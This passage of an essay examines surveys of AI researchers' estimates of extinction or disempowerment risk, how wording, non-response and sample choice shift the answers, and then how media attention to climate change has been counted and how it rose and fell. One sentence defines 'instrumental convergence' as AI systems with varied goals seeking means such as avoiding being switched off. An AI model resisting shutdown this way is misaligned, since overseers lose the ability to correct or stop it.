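| **2022** | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| **2023** | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| **2024** | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round of the survey, in which the median respondent gave extremely good outcomes a 20 per cent chance and extremely bad ones a 5 per cent chance. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

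AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the main question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. When the team combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 people gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, has the same median and number of answers.

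The commentator Richard Hanania cites a survey from December 2024, without naming it, and gives its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent. This is almost certainly the AI Impacts round, since the date and the upper two figures match. Portfolio and Smartmania don't report the 1 per cent figure, so Hanania is the only source for it. It is believable, because a quarter of respondents to the older question in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

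The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, largely because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10. This keeps the median still for a while and then makes it jump. If about 15 of the 1,489 respondents in 2024 had written 5 instead of 10, the combined median would have fallen below 10. The mean on the main question rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so concern probably grew, but it came nowhere near doubling.

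Portfolio notes that the answers were already more than 18 months old at publication, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The survey cannot show how these researchers would have answered, or how the same 1,580 people would answer now.

### How the wording changes the answer

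Grace's team randomly gives each person one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the general version, 10 per cent for the version covering only extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI, and 5 per cent for the version covering the next 100 years.

The 10 per cent is inconsistent with the answer to the broader question, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and can't be likelier than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a random group of researchers gave the narrower event twice the probability that another group gave the broader one. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The gap between the two wordings in 2023 was as large as the rise in the main question's median between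 2023 and 2024.

The effect is much bigger for questions about timing. In the 2024 round, the typical respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. Other respondents were asked when every occupation could be automated, and their answer was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, though the two events sound nearly the same. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the gap.

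Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a more basic objection to the 2023 round, that asking people to put a number on extinction encourages the idea that AI poses such a threat. It also discussed the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

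Katja Grace answered this and other complaints at length in *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known that questions about extinction were coming. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Almost nobody gave up when they reached the extinction questions, and 95 per cent of those who answered anything got to the last page. On funding, she points out that, to reduce bias, the team spent about $100,000 on paying respondents, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted a biased result.

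The survey team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. This is the team's best evidence, because it shows that worried enthusiasts can't have produced the result.

But the same finding partly supports the complaint about wording. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, some of them may be writing 5 per cent to mean "unlikely". In a 2023 experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues showed respondents examples of rare events, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The extinction probabilities came out nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording.

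Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that a person who means one in a million would naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. This last point is persuasive, since people who have spent time on the question have presumably come across other small probabilities. Even so, answers that can change so much with the question's format are a poor basis for arguing that the chance is 5 per cent rather than 1 or 10. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

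She also concedes that the answers are hard to interpret because the question combines extinction with disempowerment. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Someone who thinks humans will survive but lose all say over their future gives the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die, and headline writers will probably describe both as "extinction".

### Who does not reply

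Nine out of ten people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not take part. This is ordinary for such a large survey. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 per cent. Based on that analysis, she expected a rate of about 10 per cent when more than 20,000 people are invited. The results can still be misleading if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

In the 2024 round, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, the share among everyone invited would be about 5 per cent. That extreme case is very unlikely, but the responses alone can't rule it out, so Grace has to argue from other evidence.

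In 2023, only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so at most roughly that share came from the small community of people who work on AI safety. She thinks this community is probably overrepresented. Some people who object to the focus on long-term risks are also missing. When the team asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, 2 of the 12 who answered gave reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to those risks.

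Her team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These two biases push in opposite directions, and neither looks large enough to change whether the field as a whole appears worried.

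### Forecasters and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel several times a year. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events in past competitions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

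The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. It did not report one overall probability that AI would cause this. It asked for separate forecasts for a world in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and for one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were as follows:

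| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single figure for the risk depends on how likely each world is. If these were the only two possibilities and were equally likely, the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 6 per cent. Someone sure of rapid progress would put it at 10 per cent. Two experts who agree on how dangerous AI would be at each rate of progress can therefore disagree about the total risk because they expect different rates.

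The figure of 0.08 per cent is also relevant to the lightning experiment because it shows that these panellists were willing to give fractions of a per cent. They still gave 5 and 10 per cent for the later dates in the rapid world, so at least in this group, a habit of treating 5 as the smallest available number can't explain the answers.

The panel's most quotable result is that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event is much smaller than those in the table, and the crash of one airliner can kill that many people. A headline saying that most experts expect an AI disaster by 2050 would be accurate in a sense, but readers would probably picture something far closer to the events in the table, to which the same experts gave between 1 and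 5 per cent by that date.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures from a different panel that look far more alarming. Its 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer, see how the group answered and then revise their views. They judged that, without new precautions, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, and that five still did with practical precautions. Catastrophic outcomes included those causing more than a million deaths, but also those causing a loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died.

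This is hard to reconcile with the forecasting panel's estimates. The Forecasting Research experts thought that if the smaller harm event came by 2050, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, which works out at roughly a 15 per cent chance overall by 2031. If the Delphi panel's 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 85 per cent. The risks aren't independent, and slow harms such as unemployment could cost $100 billion without any single event, which accounts for some of the gap. The Delphi experts were probably also more worried, but we can't tell by how much because the two panels used different definitions.

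The long-range answers in most of these surveys can't be checked for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get round this by asking the same people about nearer events. In the summer and autumn of 2022, it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments in teams. This did little to bring the two groups together. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and about 2 per cent.

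In 2025 the institute first checked the tournament's short-range forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

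The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so the check doesn't show whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent was the better estimate. The check does give some reason to think the 2022 numbers are out of date. The experts on the 2026 panel consider fast progress much more dangerous than slow progress. If the tournament's forecasters thought the same and expected slower progress than occurred, many of their estimates were too low by their own reasoning.

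### How the choice of people moves the answer

In February 2026, before a summit on threats to humanity's survival, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in that field and in AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent. The median was two and a half times the one AI Impacts found among AI researchers in general, even though the summit question set a deadline and the main AI Impacts question does not. The summit question also covered causes other than AI, which may explain a little of the gap.

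An audience can be more worried about AI than researchers are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard University event that used nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend. It also lists changes to the wording and answer format, and the progress of AI in the two years between the surveys.

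Interviews with insiders are even more selective. Smartmania describes a series in which the campaign group Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some people close to the technology are very worried, but they can't show how common such views are inside the companies.

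In the climate surveys, agreement on warming rises with expertise. It is harder to tell whether worry about AI does too, because people rarely choose a career in AI safety unless they already think the danger is serious. Climate scientists may choose their subject for many reasons, and Myers and her colleagues could measure expertise by the number of papers a person had published on climate, whatever the papers concluded. AI has no equally neutral measure of who knows most about the risk of catastrophe.

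*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that people become worried once they understand the arguments. It could equally mean that people who are already worried read about them, while those who find the subject implausible don't bother. One survey at one date can't show which explanation is right.

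Small polls are also imprecise. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026 among 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, against 29.1 per cent who expected it to be bad. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the poll shows little more than that many researchers take the risk seriously.

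Reports can also make the same poll look different. Playtech led with the nearly 40 per cent of researchers who wanted AI development slowed. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) writes that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same poll favoured slowing or stopping it. Both figures can be true, because the larger one includes those who wanted a complete stop.

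The lowest measure of concern comes from a survey that did not mention extinction to respondents. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers wrote about their worries in their own words. The study team sorted the answers by hand and found that the concerns were varied and mostly about immediate social effects. According to Portfolio, only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence as their main worry.

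Grace points out that the response rate for that survey was 4 per cent and that outsiders can't check how its organisers selected the population. She runs the rival survey, but these are fair criticisms. They probably don't explain the whole difference, because the two surveys measured different things. A homeowner may worry most about a leaking roof and still think a fire is likely enough to insure against. The AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern. In 2024, 83 per cent of them thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI whose goals don't match what people want.

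### A share is not a probability

The percentages in "97 per cent of climate scientists agree" and "AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent" measure different things, though people often compare them as if they were on the same scale. The 97 per cent is the share of a group who agreed with a statement, and it doesn't measure how much warming any of them expected. The 5 per cent is the middle answer when researchers each gave a probability, so it doesn't mean that 5 per cent of researchers are worried or that 95 per cent think AI is safe.

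In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes no chance and nearly half gave them 10 per cent or more, so only about a quarter of the answers fell in between. The median therefore doesn't mean that most researchers think the chance is about 5 per cent. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows each person's answer as a separate column, which gives a far better picture of researchers' views than the median does.

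Five experts could give very different estimates of the chance that AI kills most of humanity this century and still agree on whether governments should act to reduce it.

| Expert | Group A: chance | Group A: act? | Group B: chance | Group B: act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2% | Yes | 5% | Yes |
| **2** | 1% | Yes | 5% | Yes |
| **3** | 5% | Yes | 5% | No |
| **4** | 10% | Yes | 5% | No |
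| **5** | 20% | Yes | 5% | No |

Both groups have a median of 5 per cent, so a journalist who knew only the median could not tell them apart. In Group A the highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, but everyone wants action. This can be rational, because with about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.2 per cent chance of killing all of them is equivalent to 16 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify some spending on prevention. In Group B the experts all give the same estimate but disagree about what to do, perhaps because three of them think any government action would fail or do more harm than good.

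AI researchers resemble Group A on some questions and Group B on others. In the 2024 round, 72 per cent wanted more or much more research on AI safety. In the study of 111 experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. When AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. The field agrees fairly widely that the danger deserves study, but there is little agreement on how large it is or whether to slow down. Hanania's conclusion from the spread of probabilities, that "the field can't agree on anything", is therefore too strong.

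AI's place in the grid of agreement and attention also depends on the claim being judged. AI moves towards the high-agreement row if the claim is that catastrophe deserves serious research, but stays in the low-agreement row if the claim is that catastrophe is likely, since only about a quarter of respondents in 2024 put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

Climate scientists also disagree about numbers, but much less than AI researchers do. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C, a range whose top is 1.6 times its bottom. If Hanania's lower quartile is right, the middle half of the AI researchers' answers runs from 1 to 25 per cent. AI researchers are estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, whereas climate scientists can test their estimates against measured temperatures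 and records of past climates.

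## Counting coverage: how attention is measured, and how it rose and fell for climate

Public attention can be measured with newspaper archives, search engine logs and polls about what worries people. Each measures a different kind of attention, so the same month can look like a surge in one and a lull in another. Global warming illustrates these methods well because researchers have counted its coverage from 1981 to the summer of 2026.

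### Counting articles

The simplest way to measure media attention is to count articles in an index or archive. In *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?* (1996), the sociologist Allan Mazur did this to show the effect of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. An index of American magazines listed an average of seven articles a year on pesticides in the two years before the book and more than 30 a year in the three years after.

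The main running count of climate coverage comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory, which Max Boykoff leads at the University of Colorado Boulder. His team searches news archives for "climate change" or "global warming" across 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries, according to the university's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026).

A raw count like this takes no account of how much else the same outlets published. The attention share does:

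attention share = items on the topic / all items published

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented newspaper that expanded its website over ten years:

| | Items on the topic | All items | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2010** | 200 | 20,000 | 1.0% |
| **2020** | 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% |

The count rose by half while the share fell by 40 per cent, so people looking for the topic would find more to read in 2020, though they would come across it less often when browsing.

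The error can also run the other way. If a newspaper cuts staff and publishes a third less of everything, its climate count will fall by a third even if its editors care about the subject as much as before. Mike Schäfer, a communication researcher at the University of Zurich, raised this problem in Mooney's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025), and Boykoff agreed that the Observatory's figures don't adjust for it. The figures also count an opinion piece that mentions climate once the same as a long investigation, and they leave out newsletters, social media and specialist climate sites. Updates to the ProQuest archive can also change search results, so *Proquest searches of climate norms* (2022) gives the date of every search.

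GDELT, a free database that monitors online news worldwide in dozens of languages, partly solves the denominator problem. It can express coverage of a topic as a percentage of all the articles it monitored in the same period. But its list of websites changes over time, so a topic's share can change if GDELT adds a thousand business sites. A single agency story reprinted by 200 local papers may count 200 times. Software also assigns subjects to the articles and translates the foreign ones. It makes mistakes, and nobody checks each article.

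### Whether a search finds the right articles

Any keyword search finds some irrelevant articles and misses some relevant ones. Researchers measure the two errors separately:

precision = relevant items found / all items found

recall = relevant items found / all relevant items that exist

A common summary of the two is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a researcher wants to count articles about catastrophic AI risk and searches one month of an archive for "AI risk". The search finds 400 articles, but only 100 are about catastrophe. The rest are about banks managing the "AI risk" in their lending or investors who fear that technology shares will fall. The search also misses 150 articles about catastrophe that use terms like "extinction" or "loss of control" instead. Precision is 100/400, or 25 per cent. Recall is 100/250, or 40 per cent, and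 F1 is 0.31.

The next month, share prices drop and newspapers print 300 more articles on AI risk to investors. The search now finds 700, so a chart would show attention to AI risk up by 75 per cent, although the number of articles about catastrophe is still 250.

A poor search can still show the trend accurately if its precision and recall stay constant, because the count is then wrong by the same factor every month. The true number of relevant articles equals the number found, times precision, divided by recall, so in the first month of the example it is 400 × 0.25 / 0.40 = 250. Precision then fell from 25 to 14 per cent, and the researcher mistook that for a rise in attention.

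The search term "global cooling" is likely to have this fault over long periods. In an archive from the 1970s, the phrase usually refers to the climate. In recent news, a search for it will probably return articles about the 1970s scare and some about the world market for air conditioners. Searching for the phrase would also miss older stories that mentioned only a new ice age.

Even a search for a phrase as plain as "climate change" returns many articles about other subjects. *Noise Pollution*, a study of search terms in news research, searched 56 online outlets for climate change or global warming and sampled 500 of the resulting articles at random. Climate change was the main subject of only 283, or 57 per cent, and the others mentioned it in passing. The study then tested up to 40 combinations of terms and chose one with 86 per cent precision and 83 per cent recall. For the years 2016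 to 2020, the original search found 97,828 articles and the refined one 45,532.

The two searches gave curves of much the same shape, but the plain search peaked in January 2017 and the refined one in June. Donald Trump took office that January, and many articles probably mentioned climate in a list of his policies. In June he announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which was itself a climate story. Someone relying on the plain search would therefore have misidentified the event that drew the most attention to climate.

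The 83 per cent recall is probably an overestimate. The team took its 500 test articles from the results of the plain search, so an article about melting glaciers that used neither phrase could not be among them, and missing it would not lower the refined search's score. Still, it is unusual to test search terms at all. Only about one in eight of the 105 earlier studies the team reviewed reported any measure of how well the search had worked.

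Changes in vocabulary could distort the Observatory's counts. James Painter of the University of Oxford told Mooney that many British articles now discuss the "net zero" target without using either of the Observatory's phrases. Rogelio Fernández Reyes, a member of the Observatory's group in Seville, replied to Mooney with a partial test. In Spanish newspapers from 2000 to 2024, adding terms such as "climate crisis" and "greenhouse gases" changed the count by 11.9 per cent. That difference is too small to explain a large fall in coverage, but it is an average over 25 years and could be larger in the most recent years.

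### Searches, books and polls

Google Trends measures what people look up, which may be nearer to public interest than what editors print. It first works out the share of all searches in a place and period that were for a given term. It then rescales the shares so that the highest in the chosen window becomes 100:

index = 100 × share in the period / highest share in the window

A headline that interest in a subject has "hit 100" on Google Trends means only that the subject's share of searches was never higher in the chosen period. Suppose that "global warming" made up 8 in every million searches in 2007, 4 in 2026, and no more than 4 in any other year. The score for 2026 would be 50 if the period started in 2004, but 100 if it started in 2020. Google also works from a sample of searches, so the same query can return slightly different scores on different days. The data begin in 2004, too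 late to cover the cooling stories or the first wave of concern about warming.

Word frequencies in books go back much further. Google's Ngram Viewer divides the number of times a phrase appears in a given year's books by the total number of phrases of the same length in those books. Books take years to write, so their word frequencies lag behind changes in attention. Each edition counts once however many people read it, so *Silent Spring* has no more weight than a technical manual of the same length. The mix of books also changes. If a library acquires more scientific works from later decades, "greenhouse effect" will become more frequent in its collection even if public interest has not grown.

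Gallup has polled Americans since the 1930s on the most important problem facing the country, which makes the question useful for comparisons over long periods. But each problem competes with all the others, so fewer people might name climate after a war starts or prices rise, even if they are just as concerned about it as before.

Poll answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions the subject. Kasperson reports in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* that climate change did not appear among the environmental worries that Americans volunteered in 1983, 1984 or 1985. In 1986, when a pollster first explained the greenhouse effect to people, 24 per cent called it a very serious problem. In a poll from the winter of 1987–88, 33 per cent did, but it ranked only 24th of 28 environmental hazards. These results could all be accurate, since people may call a danger serious when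 a pollster names it but seldom bring it up themselves, as in the surveys of AI researchers.

### The wave of 1987 to 1990

Mazur (1998) points out that experts had known for years about climate change, the thinning of the ozone layer, the loss of rainforest and the extinction of species before American news media covered them prominently between 1987 and 1990. The public took notice of warming in the hot, dry summer of 1988. That June, James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Ungar (1992) writes in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* that scientists' claims had attracted little public attention until the drought created a scare. The drought gave reporters a news peg, a fresh event to tie the story to, as droughts and severe winters had done for the cooling stories, although one dry summer in one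 country was weak evidence of global warming.

Coverage of other environmental issues also made warming more prominent. Mazur and Lee (1993) found that several issues promoted by different groups became important stories at about the same time, and that each drew attention to the others. They credit *The New York Times* and a few other national news organisations, along with their sources, but think nobody planned the result. Mazur describes a similar coincidence in 1962, when parts of *Silent Spring* appeared in *The New Yorker* the same summer as reports that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects.

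The communication researcher Craig Trumbo measured the wave in a study published in 1995. He recorded the column inches that newspapers, magazines and science journals gave to global warming from 1981 to 1992, the minutes it received on television news, and the responses of several groups, including the public. All seven of his series rose together to a peak between 1989 and 1990 and then declined until the end of 1992, according to Dunwoody's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*.

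The wave of coverage looks small by later standards. Trumbo counted 195 stories in *The New York Times*, 49 in *The Wall Street Journal* and 23 in *Newsweek*, and none of the three big television networks ran more than 34 on its evening news. *New Scientist* published 207. *The New York Times* printed 221 articles mentioning the subject in January 2026 alone, a month that Grist uses to show how far the paper's coverage has fallen. The comparison is loose because the recent figure includes passing mentions, but the difference in scale is clear.

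The early coverage seems to have made people aware of the problem. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect was 38 per cent in 1981 and 40 per cent in 1987, then rose to 86 per cent within a few years. But the share who called global warming the most important environmental problem was usually between 5 and 9 per cent, and peaked at 12 per cent in November 1989.

Attention then faded while the evidence improved. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded for the first time that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Yet Mazur found that warming and the other global hazards regained little coverage between 1992 and 1996, even though the problems were getting worse and the White House was supposedly sympathetic.

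### Coverage since 2004

Attention later returned. *Media attention for climate change around the world*, by Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, found that coverage increased between 1996 and 2010 in all 27 countries studied. In the Observatory's worldwide series, which starts in 2004, coverage peaked in 2007 and 2009, then stayed lower for years before reaching a record in 2021.

It has fallen sharply since that record. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) gives the figures for 2025, and the group's monthly summaries for July and August, *Uncharted territory* (2026) and *Windfall war profits* (2026), continue the series:

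| Period | Change in worldwide coverage | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | −38% | 2021 |
| **2025** | −14% | 2024 |
| **January to July 2026** | Just under −28% | Same months of 2025 |
| **January to August 2026** | −25% | Same months of 2025 |
| **August 2026** | −2% | August 2025 |

If coverage for the whole of 2026 were 25 per cent below 2025, it would be a little under half the 2021 level. The total will probably be higher, because heat waves, drought and wildfires had brought coverage almost back to its 2025 level by August. In the European Union, where the summer was especially severe, coverage that month was 33 per cent higher than a year earlier. Kasperson predicted a similar pattern before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. He expected coverage of a slowly changing climate to oscillate, with the media taking up the cause in years of extreme events and moving on in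 ordinary ones.

Shrinking newspapers can't explain the whole decline, because climate's share of the news has fallen too. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* reports that climate pieces averaged 2.2 per cent of news content from January 2021 to November 2024 and 1.2 per cent from December 2024 to March 2026.

The choice of starting point makes the fall in coverage look worse. The pandemic had delayed a major United Nations climate conference from 2020 to late 2021, and Mooney suggests that a year's worth of delayed stories came out with it. Grist's figure of a 66 per cent drop at *The New York Times* compares October 2021, just before that conference opened, with January 2026, when no conference was near. But the Observatory ranks 2025 tenth by volume among its 22 years, ahead of every year from 2010 to 2018.

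The year 2025 was also the third-warmest on record, so the weather doesn't explain the decline in coverage. Boykoff points to newsroom cuts, editors' sense that readers are tired of climate stories, and a Trump administration that produces more news than reporters can follow. The November climate conference in Brazil shows how much coverage depends on politics. These meetings usually bring a burst of articles, but the American government sent no representatives, and the five leading American newspapers published only 362 articles mentioning climate that month, fewer than in any other month of the year except May. Worldwide, coverage rose slightly.

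### Why attention rises and falls

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) gives the best-known explanation of why attention rises and falls. It argues that most public "crises" in America follow an "issue-attention cycle" of growing interest and then boredom, which depends less on real conditions than people suppose. At first only experts and interest groups know of a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. As people gradually learn what they would have to give up to solve it, they become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the final stage the problem gets occasional bursts of attention, while agencies and laws created during the alarm remain.

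In 1988, Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a different mechanism, in which problems compete for scarce attention. A newspaper has limited pages and a legislature has limited hours, so a problem can lose its place to a more dramatic one even if nobody has grown tired of it. Ungar built on their model to explain the attention to warming in 1988. He argued that the drought made the public receptive to claims about warming, and that this receptiveness faded as the drought receded.

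Mazur is more interested in what coverage does to its audience. He holds that public concern and government action rise and fall with the sheer quantity of coverage, more or less regardless of what the stories say. The quantity depends heavily on a few leading news organisations that the rest of the media follow. (Whether coverage favours the warnings that turn out to be true is a separate question, which he tested on 31 past cases.)

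A single wave, such as that of 1987 to 1990, fits all three accounts, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. The long record fits Downs's account less well. His final stage allows for bursts of renewed attention, but the burst of 2021 was far bigger than the original wave. Schmidt and his colleagues found the most coverage in countries that depended on carbon and had commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which suggests that political stakes can keep a subject in the news long after its novelty has gone. Downs's point about institutions has held up better. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that the setting up and reorganising of government bodies peaked either at the height of public concern or immediately afterwards.

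Competition from other news explains several of the falls in climate coverage. American newspapers' coverage dropped to 297 articles in June 2020, when the pandemic was taking up reporters' time, and recovered afterwards, which suggests that readers had not simply become bored. But competition alone does not explain the late 1980s, when stories about ozone, rainforests and warming increased attention to one another.

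Coverage also depends on decisions inside news organisations. A former *Time* journalist recalled in Nieman Reports that the magazine ran many environmental covers under an editor called Muller, who often supplied the ideas. The covers became less frequent after Muller left in 1993, "even if the issues weren't going away". More recently, Grist reports, CBS and *The Washington Post* each laid off most of their climate staff. These cases support Mazur's emphasis on a small number of news organisations and show that coverage can fall without the public losing interest first.

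His claim about the effect on the public is harder to sustain. Trumbo's curves seem to support it at first sight, since coverage and concern rose and fell together. To find out whether one drives the other, a researcher has to look at which moves first. A simple version of the test estimates

concern this month = *a* + *b* × concern last month + *c* × coverage last month

and asks whether *c* is reliably above zero, meaning that past coverage helps to predict concern better than past concern does by itself. Trumbo used more sophisticated methods of this kind. By Dunwoody's account, he found no effect of coverage on how important the public thought global warming was, but good evidence that it influenced policy makers, who also influenced the coverage. Dunwoody cautions that he had to rely on whatever polls existed. She suggests that news can make people aware of a problem without making them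 think it more important.

Concern about climate change does not seem to have fallen with the decline in coverage since 2021. Surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, cited by Grist, found that the share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a week fell from 35 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in December 2025. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the programme, says that the number of Americans worried about climate change has hardly moved. In France, *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs* (Puel, 2026) describes worry increasing while coverage fell.

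The priority people gave the subject did change. Climate change now ranks 24th of 25 issues for American voters, and Leiserowitz says this is mainly because other issues have overtaken it. His explanation fits Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of competition well. Mazur's theory may still hold for unfamiliar dangers. In 1987 most Americans had never heard of the greenhouse effect and depended on the news to learn about it, but by 2021 most had held an opinion on global warming for years and could keep it without weekly reminders.

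## Reading the coverage: how the press presented cooling and warming

A count of articles measures how much attention a subject received, but not what the press reported about it. In 1975 Walter Sullivan of *The New York Times* wrote two stories about the world's climate less than three months apart. The May headline included "Major Cooling May Be Ahead", and the August headline began "Warming Trend Seen in Climate". A tally of climate coverage counts both stories equally, so researchers have to read the articles to learn what the press told people. They sort the articles by written rules, a method called content analysis.

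### What the 1970s articles predicted

Four magazine articles are often cited as proof of an ice-age scare: *Another Ice Age?* (Time, June 1974), Douglas's *Climate Change* (Science News, March 1975), *The Cooling World* (Newsweek, April 1975), and a 1976 article in *National Geographic*. Peterson and colleagues examined what the most frequently cited magazine pieces projected for the next few decades, setting aside the remote prospect of another ice age. The original articles support most of their reading, with one omission.

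| Article | What it told readers to expect in the coming decades | Named scientists who gave a temperature forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Time, 1974** | Cooling, with no sign of a reversal | One, who thought the cooling might be temporary |
| **Douglas, 1975** | Cooling that would not soon reverse, while carbon dioxide added half a degree by 2000 | Two, one on each side |
| **Newsweek, 1975** | Smaller harvests until 2000, perhaps starting within ten years | None |
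| **National Geographic, 1976** | No single forecast | Four, two on each side |

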